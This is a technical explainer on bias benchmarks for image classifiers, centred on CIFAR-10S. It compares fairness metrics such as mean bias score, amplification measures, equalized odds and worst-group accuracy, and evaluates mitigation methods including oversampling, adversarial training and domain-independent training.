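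### Adding another attribute

CIFAR-10S has one injected attribute, so it can't show whether a method that reduces reliance on one clue increases reliance on another. Other datasets have two injected attributes. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) uses handwritten digits whose color and background color are both misleading, and *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) adds noise and contrast changes to a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

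In Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background behind a digit each have a misleading color. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for digits where both colors, one color or neither color matches the usual pattern.

| Left color | Right color | Plain training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 100.0% | 99.6% |
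| Usual | Unusual | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| Unusual | Usual | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Plain training produced a model that relied mainly on the left color. Learning from Failure, a mitigation method, removed nearly all of that reliance but made the model depend on the right color instead. This would have looked like a success on a benchmark that injected only the left color.

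More attributes require more data. If CIFAR-10 had two independent misleading attributes, each with a skew of 95%, only 0.25% of a class's images would contradict both. That is about 12 of the 5,000 training images per class, or about one of the 500 in CIFAR-100. This may be why *VB-Mitigator* suggests skews of 90% to 99% for its digits with two misleading colors and 99% to 99.9% for those with one.

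### How other datasets pair classes with groups

CIFAR-10S is unusual in having many classes but only two groups, so color never indicates a single class the way the group does in many other datasets with injected bias.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Skew | Correct guesses from the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | 10 | 2 (color, gray) | 95% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100S, all classes together | 100 | 2 (color, gray) | 95% | 1.9% |
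| Colored MNIST | 10 | 10 colors | 95% | 95% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 kinds of image damage | 95% | 95% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 2 (land, water) | 95% | 95% |
| Spawrious | 4 | 6 environments | Varies | Varies |

Colored MNIST assigns each handwritten digit its own color. In the version that *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses, 95% of the training images of each digit have that color. If the exceptions are spread evenly over the other nine colors, color provides about 2.88 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit, four times as much as in CIFAR-10S at the same skew. A network could reach 95% training accuracy from color alone, which is impossible in CIFAR-10S.

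Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same one-to-one pattern to the CIFAR photographs, pairing each class with its own usual kind of image damage. At a skew of 95%, De Moura Matos and colleagues report that a network with plain training reached 47.2% accuracy on a test set without the correlation. The equivalent figure for CIFAR-10S was 88.5%. The stronger clue probably explains much of this difference, but damage also makes the pictures harder to recognize, and the two networks were trained differently. The comparison still shows that a skew of 95% means little unless we know how many groups there are and how they pair with the classes.

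Waterbirds images look more like ordinary photographs. Its creators cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another. In training, 95% of the birds have the background that matches their type, while in testing only half do. Grouping the five color-majority classes of CIFAR-10S into one class and the five gray-majority classes into another would give the same two-by-two pattern, but a CIFAR-10S network must also distinguish the five classes within each group.

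*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of the same name, which contains about 152,000 realistic pictures of dogs generated with a text-to-image model. The pictures show four breeds in six environments, such as desert, jungle and snow. In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own misleading environment. In the many-to-many versions, a set of breeds shares a set of environments. For example, two breeds might both appear in the desert and the jungle, so a desert background would narrow the answer to those two breeds but not distinguish between them.

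Lynch and colleagues added this arrangement because earlier benchmarks had only one-to-one correlations. CIFAR-10S is a partial exception because five classes share each majority group, but each class still has only one majority group.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the official code for the many-to-many versions of Spawrious does not match the description in the original paper. As with CIFAR-10S, anyone comparing results on these versions has to check which arrangement each researcher used.

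Changing only the group is also harder with realistic pictures than in CIFAR-10S. To put the same dog in a different environment, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses one set of models to find and outline the dog in each of two pictures. It then uses another model to fill in the space left by the second dog, and checks for any remaining trace of an animal. The procedure discards pictures when these steps fail, for instance because the edge of the picture cuts off too much of the dog.

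## The metrics and what each one measures

Researchers describe a model's behavior on CIFAR-10S with at least six different numbers, and these can rank the same models in different orders. Most of the disagreement comes from what they count. For a class c and a group g, let

A(c, g) = the share of test images of class c in group g that the model labels correctly

N(c, g) = the number of test images in group g that the model labels as class c, rightly or wrongly

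Mean accuracy, the equalized-odds difference and worst-group accuracy depend only on A. The mean bias score depends only on N, and bias amplification on CIFAR-10S depends on N and some reference data. The bias-flipped misclassification rate can't be computed from either A or N, because it compares the model's predictions on the color and gray copies of the same image.

Three hypothetical networks each classify 80% of the balanced CIFAR-10S test set correctly. The test set has 1,000 color and 1,000 gray images per class.

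- The "weak on gray" network is right on 90% of color pictures and 70% of gray pictures in every class, and it spreads its mistakes evenly over the classes.
- The "steered mistakes" network is right on 80% of every class in both groups. But when it makes a mistake on a color picture, it always answers with a color-majority class, and on a gray picture it always answers with a gray-majority class.
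- The "shortcut" network is right on 90% of the pictures that match their class's majority group and 70% of the others. Its mistakes always put a picture in the opposite half of the classes.

| | Weak on gray | Steered mistakes | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Color accuracy minus gray accuracy | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Mean bias score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equalized-odds difference, maximum and average | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
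| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 80% | 70% |

Only the steered and shortcut networks have learned which classes go with color. The weak-on-gray network could have been trained on color pictures alone.

### Mean accuracy per class and group

The main measure that Wang and colleagues use is an average over all combinations of class and group:

mean accuracy = (1 / (|C| × |G|)) × Σ A(c, g)

Here |C| is the number of classes and |G| is the number of groups, so the metric averages 20 accuracies for CIFAR-10S. The result equals ordinary accuracy on the balanced test set, but not on a skewed one. If a model correctly classifies 95% of a class's 950 color pictures and 55% of its 50 gray ones, its ordinary accuracy for that class is 93%, but the average over the two groups is 75%.

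The measure misleads when models differ in general ability, or when they reach the same accuracy in different ways, like the three networks above.

Subtracting gray accuracy from color accuracy does not isolate the bias either. Half of the classes have mostly color training images and do better on color pictures, while the other half have mostly gray ones and do better on gray. For the shortcut network, color and gray accuracy are both 80%, the average of 90% and 70%, so the 20-point gap within every class cancels out. If seven classes had mostly color images and three mostly gray, the same network would score 84% on color and 76% on gray.

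Real results show the same cancellation. As training improved in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, the mean bias score on CIFAR-10S rose from 0.01 to 0.09, but the gap between color and gray accuracy rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points.

### The mean bias score

Wang and colleagues also report a score based on how unevenly the predictions of each class fall on the two copies of the test set:

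mean bias score = (1/|C|) × Σ max(N(c, gray), N(c, color)) / (N(c, gray) + N(c, color)) − 0.5

If a model labels 1,100 color pictures and 900 gray pictures as cats, the larger share is 0.55, and cats contribute 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 to the average. The larger share is always between 0.5 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 0.5.

Even a small score can mean that most of a network's errors follow the color bias in its training data. The plainly trained network scored 0.074, which means that the average class had a split of 57.4% to 42.6%. If every class leaned toward its training majority and received about 2,000 predictions, the color-majority classes received about 5,740 of the 10,000 color pictures, 740 more than belong to them. The network made about 1,150 mistakes on each copy of the test set. On the color copy, at least 740 of these, nearly two-thirds, must have moved a picture from a gray-majority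 class to a color-majority class, and on the gray copy at least as many must have gone the other way.

The score counts correct and incorrect predictions equally, so it can be 0 even when a model recognizes one group better than the other. Suppose a class has 1,000 color and 1,000 gray test images, and receives 900 correct and 100 wrong predictions on color images, and 700 correct and 300 wrong predictions on gray ones. The class scores 0 because it has 1,000 predictions in each group, but the model recognizes 90% of its color images and only 70% of its gray ones, an equalized-odds difference of 0.2.

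Because the formula takes the maximum, it also ignores whether a class's predictions fall more on color or gray pictures. A class that was mostly in color during training adds 0.05 whether 55% of its predictions fall on color pictures or 55% fall on gray ones. A mitigation method that overcorrects can therefore get the same score as one that corrects too little. Telling them apart requires the separate color and gray counts.

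Sampling noise can only raise the score of an unbiased model, again because of the maximum. If a model has no preference, the counts for a class will still rarely be exactly equal, and any imbalance adds to the score instead of canceling out across classes. A rough estimate treats each of the n predictions of a class as an independent coin toss between color and gray. The expected contribution is then

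√(2/π) × √(0.25/n)

With 1,000 test images per class and group, n is about 2,000 and the result is roughly 0.009. With 100, as in CIFAR-100S, the result is roughly 0.03.

These figures are rough upper estimates, because the two test sets hold the same pictures and a model usually gives both copies the same answer. Only pictures whose answers differ can unbalance the counts. If a model labeled 200 pictures "cat" in just one of their two versions, at random, the expected contribution would be about 0.003. The lowest score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, 0.004, is below the coin-toss figure but still too close to zero to support fine distinctions between methods.

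Variation between training runs is a separate problem. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) trained three kinds of network five times each to predict whether a face in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, is young or has a big nose. The networks' ranking by average precision, a measure of prediction quality, was stable, but their confidence intervals for two bias measures overlapped, so the experiment could not show which kind of network was less biased. The paper also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars. The original CIFAR-10S results have error bars for mean accuracy but none for the bias score.

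Those results include an impossible mean bias score of 0.844, for a network that first predicts class and group together and then adds up the probabilities for each class. The formula cannot exceed 0.5. The same number appears in the published conference version by Wang and colleagues as well as the preprint. Given the network's accuracies of 88.3% on color and 86.4% on gray, and mistakes spread evenly over the classes, the score would be about 0.13 even if every mistake went in the direction of the skew. A misplaced decimal point is plausible, since 0.084 would be close to the score for plain training, but that is a guess, and this entry is best left out when collecting scores from the table.

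### Reliance on color is different from amplification

Wang and colleagues call the mean bias score a measure of bias amplification, following Zhao and colleagues. The name is misleading because the score compares a model's predictions with the even split of the test set, not with the 95/5 split of the training data.

A model that reproduced the training skew in its predictions would score 0.45, six times the 0.074 of the plainly trained network. Its accuracy could not exceed 55%, because it would assign 9,500 of the 10,000 color pictures to the color-majority classes, where only 5,000 belong. A score of 0.074 therefore shows that the network relies on color, but not that it has amplified the skew in its training data.

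To find out whether a model has amplified the skew in its training set, researchers need a test set with the same skew. Out of 1,000 color pictures in such a set, 950 belong to color-majority classes and 50 to gray-majority ones. If two models both move 20% of the gray-majority pictures, or ten of them, into color-majority classes, they can still differ in how many pictures they move the other way. A model that moves 0.5% of the color-majority pictures, about five, ends up with 955 color-majority predictions and amplifies the skew. A model that moves 2%, or 19, ends up with 941 and weakens it. On the balanced test set, if both behave the same way on gray pictures, their mean bias scores would be 0.098 and 0.090, so models with nearly identical scores can have opposite effects on the skew.

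The mean bias score also becomes meaningless on an unbalanced test set. If 80% of the smiling people in a test set are women, a perfect smile detector makes 80% of its positive predictions on women, and the formula gives it a score of 0.30.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues use a different formula for CelebA, where the test images are unevenly divided. They take the share of an attribute's positive predictions that fall on its more common gender and subtract the true share. A perfect classifier scores 0, and a model scores below 0 if its predictions are more evenly divided than the data. Plain training scored 0.010 on CelebA, about a seventh of its score on CIFAR-10S, but this doesn't mean it was seven times less biased there, because the two scores are measured from different baselines.

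### How researchers measure amplification

The measure that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017 begins with the share of a class that belongs to each group:

b(c, g) = n(c, g) / Σ n(c, g′)

Here n(c, g) is the number of images with class c and group g, and the sum runs over all groups. They calculate this share once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new images. For each class, they keep the groups whose training share is above 1/|G|, which is one half when there are two groups. They then subtract the training share from the predicted share, add up the differences and divide by the number of classes. For cooking in imSitu, women's share of the cooks rose from 67% in the training labels to 84% in the predictions, so the bias grew by 0.17.

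This calculation is easy to run because it needs no correct labels for the new images, but it assumes that those images come from the same distribution as the training data. The balanced CIFAR-10S test set has a different distribution, so even a perfect classifier would score 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45 on it.

Wang and Russakovsky found three further problems and proposed a replacement. It compares how often the model predicts a class within each group with how often that class really occurs there:

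directional amplification = (1 / (|G| × |C|)) × Σ s(g, c) × [P(Ŷ = c | G = g) − P(Y = c | G = g)]

The sign s(g, c) is +1 if the class and group occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning that P(Y = c, G = g) > P(Y = c) × P(G = g), and −1 otherwise. A positive result means that the model has strengthened existing associations, either by predicting a class too often for a group where it is already common or too rarely for a group where it is already rare.

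The examples below are based on their counts for a model that predicts whether a person in a picture is painting and always has the person's gender correct.

| True labels | What the model does | 2017 measure | Directional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting | Misses all ten men who are painting | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting | Labels all women as painting | 0.033 | 0.10 |
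| 20 of 30 women and 30 of 90 men are painting | Labels all women and no men as painting | −0.60 | 0.33 |

The models in the top two rows each make ten mistakes that strengthen the link between women and painting, but the 2017 measure gives one of them six times the score of the other. This is because the measure uses only the majority group's share of the class, and removing ten men raises women's share of the painters more than adding ten women does.

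In the bottom row, the cutoff of one half picks the wrong group because men outnumber women. Men make up 60% of the painters, although women are twice as likely to paint. A model that takes the real association between women and painting to its extreme therefore gets a negative score. Wang and Russakovsky found a real case in COCO, where 56% of the gender-labeled images with an oven show a man, which is less than men's share of the dataset. The 2017 measure counted the model's tendency to associate ovens with women as a reduction in bias of 0.10. The training data in CIFAR-10S cannot cause this mistake, because half of the images are in color and half are gray.

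The 2017 measure also conflates two kinds of error. In COCO, men appear in 70% of the training images with a keyboard, but the figure in the model's predictions was 83%. The model might have predicted keyboards too often in images of men, or labeled too many people in keyboard images as men. Wang and Russakovsky measured these errors separately. The model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the images with men, although 0.32% contain one, so it was not overpredicting keyboards. But it labeled the person as a man in 78% of the keyboard images, compared with the true 70%. The error was in the gender prediction, so correcting the object detector would not have helped.

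An experiment with masks shows how this mixture can mislead. Wang and Russakovsky trained networks to predict both objects and gender from COCO images, first with the people visible, then partly hidden and finally completely hidden. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.014 and then 0.019, as if hiding people made the bias worse. But the directional measure for gender's effect on object predictions fell from 0.001 to −0.004 and −0.005. The reverse effect, of objects on gender predictions, rose from 0.027 to 0.043 and 0.049 because the networks had to guess gender from the objects. The change from partly to completely hidden is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. This confusion doesn't arise on CIFAR-10S when the model predicts only the class and the researcher already knows which pictures are gray.

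The cutoff for a positive prediction can also change a metric's value. The model from the 2017 experiments labeled 75.6% of people in COCO as men, although the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff so that the totals agreed, the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction method reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the apparent amplification had come from a general tendency to predict "man". A CIFAR-10S model normally picks the most probable class, so it needs no cutoff, but face-attribute results depend on one.

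Amplification measures show whether a model's errors strengthen or weaken an association, which a gap in accuracy cannot show. Suppose that 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting, and a model is right about every man. If it wrongly labels five women who are not painting as painting, it strengthens the association between women and painting. Its accuracy on women is 87.5%, and directional amplification is +0.0625. If it instead misses five women who are painting, its accuracy is the same, but directional amplification is −0.0625 because the association is weaker.

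### Choosing what to compare the predictions with

The directional formula fails on the balanced CIFAR-10S test set because it gives every model a perfect score of zero, even one that puts all color pictures in color-majority classes. Every class makes up 10% of both groups, so no pair of class and group occurs more often than by chance, and the formula gives every difference between predicted and true shares a sign of −1. Within each group, the predicted shares of the ten classes add up to 100%, as do the true shares, so the differences add up to zero.

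A researcher can avoid this by taking the signs from the training data. The network with a mean bias score of 0.074 would then have a directional amplification of about 0.015, because each color-majority class receives about 11.5% of the color predictions instead of 10%. If the researcher also takes the true shares from the training data, where they are 19% for color-majority classes and 1% for the others, the same predictions give about −0.075. Both values are correct, but the first compares the predictions with shares in the test data and the second with shares in the training data, so a paper that reports amplification on CIFAR-10S needs to specify which it uses.

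Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) use a cleaner arrangement in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They also inject bias into CIFAR images, but they give the test set the same skew as the training set and take the true shares from that test set. A score of 0 then means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, and Hall and colleagues point out that such predictions can still be biased.

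With language models, there may be no correct answer to use as a reference. Wang and Russakovsky asked a model to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Amplification was 0.137 when measured against an equal split between "he" and "she", and −0.125 when measured against the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the United States. The model's answers were the same both times, so whether it appeared to exaggerate or soften stereotypes depended only on the reference.

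Amplification is a limited measure even when the reference is well chosen. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that removing it only brings a model back to the level of bias in its training data. For example, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification on COMPAS, the criminal-risk dataset, at nearly any cutoff for "high risk". But at every realistic cutoff, people who did not reoffend were labeled high risk much more often in one racial group than in another. The arrest records behind the labels may be biased, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of fairness.

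A later proposal, *DPA* (2024), keeps the direction from group to class but replaces the fixed formula with a second model, called an attacker, that guesses the class from the group alone. It compares how well the attacker guesses the true classes with how well it guesses the first model's predictions. Measured by accuracy, an attacker given only whether a CIFAR-10S test picture was in color would guess 10% of the true classes correctly, and about 11.5% of the plainly trained network's predictions. The comparison still depends on a reference dataset, and *DPA* does not settle which one to use.

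### The equalized-odds difference

Equalized odds requires a model to treat images of the same true class alike in both groups. Jung and colleagues turn it into two numbers:

maximum difference = the largest value of |A(c, color) − A(c, gray)| in any class

average difference = (1/|C|) × Σ |A(c, color) − A(c, gray)|

With more than two groups, Jung and colleagues use the largest gap between any two of them. If nine classes have a gap of 0.02 and one has a gap of 0.30, the maximum across classes is 0.30 and the average is 0.048. They report both because the average can hide one badly affected class, while the maximum doesn't show how large the gaps are in the others.

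With more than two classes, these numbers are weaker than full equalized odds because they use only correct answers. Full equalized odds also requires the mistakes to be distributed the same way in both groups. The steered network is right on 80% of every class in both groups, so its equalized-odds difference is 0, but it labels color pictures with color-majority classes far more often than it should. Its mean bias score of 0.10 reflects this. The weak-on-gray network has a mean bias score of 0 but an equalized-odds difference of 0.20. Reporting both measures therefore catches biases that either one alone would miss.

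Neither version of the difference separates a learned shortcut from a general weakness on gray pictures, because the absolute value removes the sign. On CIFAR-10S, subtracting each class's minority-group accuracy from its majority-group accuracy and averaging the signed results would separate the two. The shortcut network would score 0.20, since it is more accurate on every class's majority group. The weak-on-gray network would score 0, because the gaps in the color-majority classes cancel those in the gray-majority ones.

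The maximum is also sensitive to noise, especially with many classes. If a model with no real gap were right on 90% of the images in every class of CIFAR-10S, and its results on the two copies were independent, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 0.025. On CIFAR-100S, with 100 images per class and group and 70% accuracy, it would be about 0.18. As with the mean bias score, these are rough upper estimates because the two copies show the same pictures. Even so, a maximum difference of 0.10 could be strong evidence of bias on CIFAR-10S and hardly any on CIFAR-100S.

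### Switching the group of a single picture

The bias-flipped misclassification rate, which Lee and colleagues use for Split CIFAR-100S, follows individual pictures instead of comparing totals:

rate = (correctly classified images that become wrong when the group is switched) / (correctly classified images)

Suppose that a class has 1,000 test pictures, each in color and gray, with these results:

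| | Gray copy right | Gray copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Color copy right | 800 | 90 |
| Color copy wrong | 80 | 30 |

The model correctly classifies 890 color copies and 880 gray ones, an accuracy gap of one percentage point. But it gets 90 of those 890 pictures wrong in gray, and 80 of those 880 wrong in color. Across both directions, 170 of 1,770 correct classifications, or 9.6%, become wrong when the other copy is used. The accuracy gap is much smaller because it reflects only the difference between 90 and 80.

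But not all of that 9.6% is due to the skew. A gray copy contains less information, so some pictures would be harder to recognize even for a network trained on equal numbers of color and gray images in every class. The rate for such a network serves as a baseline, and Lee and colleagues include it as the 50% level among their seven skew levels. The rate also covers only the pictures that a model gets right, so two models may be scored on different pictures. A model that always answers "frog" is rarely right but has a rate of 0%, because its answer never changes.

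To calculate the rate, researchers need an attribute they can change without altering anything else in the picture. Converting a color photograph to gray is easy, and they can get the color version back from the original file. Lee and colleagues also calculate the rate for ImageNet photographs by comparing versions with and without a watermark. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to associate watermarks with cartons because many of the carton pictures have one.

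Gender in a photograph can't simply be switched like this, so for the faces in CelebA, Lee and colleagues instead use the difference of classwise accuracy, which is another name for the average equalized-odds difference. They informally describe it as a group-level approximation of the flipped rate, but the approximation can be poor. In the example above, it would be 0.01, although the predictions for 17% of the pictures changed between right and wrong. With faces, a gap can also come from any other difference between the two groups' photographs.

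### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any combination of class and group:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest A(c, g)

In papers that use this measure, "group" usually means a combination of class and color, such as gray trucks, not all gray pictures. CIFAR-10S has 20 combinations, and the 100-class version of CIFAR-100S has 200. The measure is closely tied to Group DRO, a training method from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that minimizes whichever combination's training loss is currently highest.

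Average accuracy can hide near-total failure on one group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) includes an experiment on income data in which one group, Black people earning more than $50,000, has 555 members, about 1% of the data. Plain training reached an average accuracy of 0.55 but a worst-group accuracy of 0.08. Group DRO raised average accuracy to 0.70 and worst-group accuracy to 0.56.

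On CIFAR-10S, low worst-group accuracy may have more to do with a difficult class than with color. For example, one model might recognize 75% of cats in both color and gray, and at least 90% of every other class. Another might recognize 85% of color cats and 76% of gray cats, with the same accuracy as the first model on every other class. The second model has the higher worst-group accuracy, although it is the only one whose accuracy on cats depends on color.

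Wrong labels cause a similar problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one combination has many more labeling errors than the others, Group DRO either memorizes the errors or fails to equalize the losses. Errors in the test labels also lower scores, so a perfect model would score only 90% on a class in which a tenth of the labels are wrong. In CIFAR-10S, both copies of a picture have the same label, so labeling errors cannot make a perfect model look better on color than on gray, but they can determine which class has the lowest score.

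Taking the minimum over many small test sets also produces low values by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on all 200 CIFAR-100S combinations, with 100 test images in each, its lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 57%. With a true accuracy of 90% on 20 combinations of 1,000 images each, the lowest would typically be about 88%. A worst-group result on CIFAR-100S is therefore hard to interpret without the same class's accuracy in the other group and results from repeated training runs.

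## Comparing bias mitigation methods on CIFAR-10S

Before CIFAR-10S, researchers tested bias mitigation methods on different datasets and under different conditions, which made it hard to tell which worked best. Wang and colleagues compared the main kinds of method on the same images and network architecture, ResNet-18. Their results are now dated, but later papers have rerun several of the methods, and the dataset is simple enough to work out why each one helped or failed.

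| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean bias score | Group labels in training | Group labels at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.5% ± 0.3 | 0.074 | No | No |
| Oversampling | 89.1% ± 0.4 | 0.066 | Yes | No |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 83.8% ± 1.1 | 0.101 | Yes | No |
| Adversarial, gradient reversal | 84.1% ± 1.0 | 0.094 | Yes | No |
| 20-way classifier, uncorrected | 87.3% ± 0.3 | Misprinted | Yes | No |
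| 20-way classifier, corrected | 90.3% ± 0.5 | 0.040 | Yes | No |
| 20-way classifier with Reducing Bias Amplification | 88.6% ± 0.4 | 0.054 | Yes | Yes |
| One classifier per group, matching group only | 88.9% ± 0.4 | 0.069 | Yes | Yes |
| One classifier per group, both added together | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 0.004 | Yes | No |

The accuracies are averages over the color and gray copies of the test set, and the margins are two standard deviations over five training runs. Every method except plain training needs each training picture to be labeled with its group. On CIFAR-10S, a program can add these labels automatically by checking whether each picture is gray.

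### Repeating the rare pictures

Oversampling changes only how often each picture appears during training. On CIFAR-10S, drawing the exceptions in each class 19 times as often makes the two groups equally common. Color then no longer predicts the class, which should remove the reason to rely on it.

In practice, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, barely more than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues point out that repeating pictures adds no information and makes it easier for a network to memorize them. Without random cropping and mirroring, accuracy with oversampling fell to 79.2%. Cropping and mirroring can turn each picture into 162 versions (81 crop positions, each with a mirror image), so the exceptions are less repetitive. Plain training would presumably lose accuracy without them too, so oversampling is not responsible for the whole ten-point drop.

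The gain may also have been small because both the plain and the oversampled network reached zero training loss. Once a network fits every training picture, giving the exceptions more weight has little further effect.

### Removing color from the features

Adversarial training works on a network's features, the numbers it computes from a picture before choosing a class. A second classifier, called the adversary, learns to predict from these features whether the picture is in color. Training adjusts the features so that they predict the class well but make it hard to tell whether the picture is in color. The reasoning is that the network cannot use this information if its features don't contain it.

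Wang and colleagues tried two versions of adversarial training. Uniform confusion pushes the adversary's prediction toward 50% color and 50% gray. Gradient reversal pushes it toward the wrong answer, and an extra step removes any part of an adjustment that would help the adversary. Both reached about 84% accuracy, more than four points below plain training, and both had a higher mean bias score than plain training.

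The training removed some of the group information. A linear classifier could use the features to tell color from gray pictures with 99.0% accuracy before the training and 78.2% after, which is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out why this hurts accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained a network only on color pictures, so that it had no skew to learn from. A linear classifier using the network's features could still distinguish color from gray pictures 82% of the time. Features that help recognize objects therefore also carry information about color, and suppressing that information can damage them. The researchers compare this to a nurse applying for a loan, whose job suggests that she is a woman but also helps the lender judge whether she can repay.

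This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole loss. The network trained only on gray pictures reached 93.0% on color test images, so a model can score far above 84% without using color.

The skew provides another explanation, because anyone who knows a picture's class in the CIFAR-10S training set can guess its group with 95% accuracy. Features that identify the class perfectly would let the adversary do the same. Pushing the adversary toward 50% accuracy therefore means blurring the boundary between color-majority and gray-majority classes. Wang and colleagues' plots of the adversarial features show classes overlapping. A training set with equal numbers of color and gray pictures in every class would not create this conflict.

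The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The adversarial networks trained for 500 passes with the Adam optimizer (a rule for adjusting the network's weights), while plain training used stochastic gradient descent. The results include no plainly trained network with the adversarial networks' settings. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found that the choice of optimizer clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, so the different optimizers may account for some of the gap.

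### Correcting for the training frequencies

A 20-way classifier predicts the group along with the class instead of hiding the group. It outputs a probability for each combination, such as "gray cat" or "color dog", and adding the two probabilities for a class gives the prediction for that class. This alone scored 87.3%, slightly worse than plain training, because the probabilities still reflect how common each combination was in the training set. A researcher can correct for this by dividing each probability by the combination's known training frequency.

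The correction starts from Bayes' rule. For a picture x, class c and group g, the probability that applies on the test set is

P_test(c, g | x) ∝ P_test(x | c, g) × P_test(c, g)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The term P_test(x | c, g) describes what pictures of a given combination look like. If gray cats look the same in training and testing, it equals P_train(x | c, g), and applying Bayes' rule to the training set gives

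P_train(x | c, g) ∝ P_train(c, g | x) / P_train(c, g)

Substituting this into the first formula gives the correction:

P_test(c, g | x) ∝ P_train(c, g | x) × P_test(c, g) / P_train(c, g)

On the balanced test set, all 20 combinations are equally common, so P_test(c, g) is constant and can be ignored. The researcher only has to divide each output by the training frequency of its combination.

Suppose most training images of cats are in color, most training images of dogs are gray, and the network receives a gray picture of a cat. It assigns a probability of 0.10 to "gray cat" and 0.90 to "gray dog".

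| | Gray cat | Gray dog |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the network | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Training frequency | 250 / 50,000 = 0.005 | 4,750 / 50,000 = 0.095 |
| Probability divided by frequency | 20 | 9.5 |
| Corrected probability | 68% | 32% |

The network's answer changes from dog to cat. It originally answered "dog" because gray dogs outnumber gray cats by 19 to 1 in the training set.

With only these two candidates, the corrected prediction is "cat" whenever the network gives "cat" a probability above 5%. The correction can therefore also make a right answer wrong, for example when the network gives a slightly unclear gray dog 0.94 for "dog" and 0.06 for "cat". It helps on average only if the probabilities are reliable.

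Networks that fit their training data perfectly are often too confident. If the network in the example had given "cat" a probability of only 0.01, the corrected scores would be 2 for "cat" and 10.4 for "dog", and the answer would still be wrong. Overconfidence may be one reason the corrected classifier still had a mean bias score of 0.040.

The correction raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%. Choosing the class with the single highest corrected output gave the same accuracy as adding the two outputs for each class. This is because the group is so easy to recognize that the model assigns nearly all the probability to outputs for the correct group.

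### Is the improvement just a matter of size?

A 20-way classifier has more outputs than a ten-way one, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra capacity explained its higher accuracy. They averaged the predictions of several networks trained without bias mitigation. Two networks reached 89.6%, and it took five, with 55.9 million parameters, to reach 90.0%. The corrected 20-way classifier reached 90.3% with 11.2 million parameters.

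Size is an unlikely explanation because the ten extra outputs add only a few thousand parameters. But the five-network average is within the error margin of the corrected classifier. The uncorrected 20-way classifier is a better control because it has the same size and training as the corrected one and differs only in how its outputs become a prediction.

### Adjusting all the predictions together

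Reducing Bias Amplification, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017, also corrects predictions after training. It limits how each class's predictions may be divided between the groups, then searches for the highest-scoring set of predictions within those limits. Because the limits apply to the predictions as a whole, the method needs every test image before it can classify any of them.

On CIFAR-10S, Wang and colleagues aimed for an even split between color and gray, with a tolerance of 5%. They also gave the method each test picture's true group so that it would work as well as possible. The method raised the accuracy of the uncorrected 20-way classifier from 87.3% to 88.6%, which is about the same as the accuracy of plain training.

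Applying the method after the frequency correction raised accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.4%. The tolerance may explain the small gain, because the corrected classifier's mean bias score was already 0.040. Its average class was therefore within five percentage points of an even split, which left the method little to change. A tighter tolerance might have done more, but the frequency correction would still be simpler because it handles each picture separately.

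### One classifier per group

The most accurate method in the comparison, which Wang and colleagues call domain-independent training, uses one network to compute features and two ten-way classifiers that take those features as input. One classifier learns from color pictures and the other from gray pictures, while the shared network learns from both. Two separate networks would each have only half of the pictures to learn from.

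Each classifier in this design only has to separate cats from dogs, trucks and so on within one group, whereas the 20-way classifier also has to distinguish a gray cat from a color cat. The color classifier can't use the presence of color as a clue because every picture it trains on has color. But its classes are still unequal, with 19 training pictures of each color-majority class for every picture of a gray-majority class.

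Giving color pictures to the color classifier and gray pictures to the gray one reached only 88.9%, even with a correction for the training frequencies. Each classifier has just 250 examples for half of its classes, and this approach ignores what the other classifier has learned about those classes.

Wang and colleagues instead ran every picture through both classifiers and added their activations, the raw scores a network normally converts into probabilities. Accuracy rose to 92.0%, and the mean bias score fell to 0.004. This method doesn't need to be given the picture's group at prediction time.

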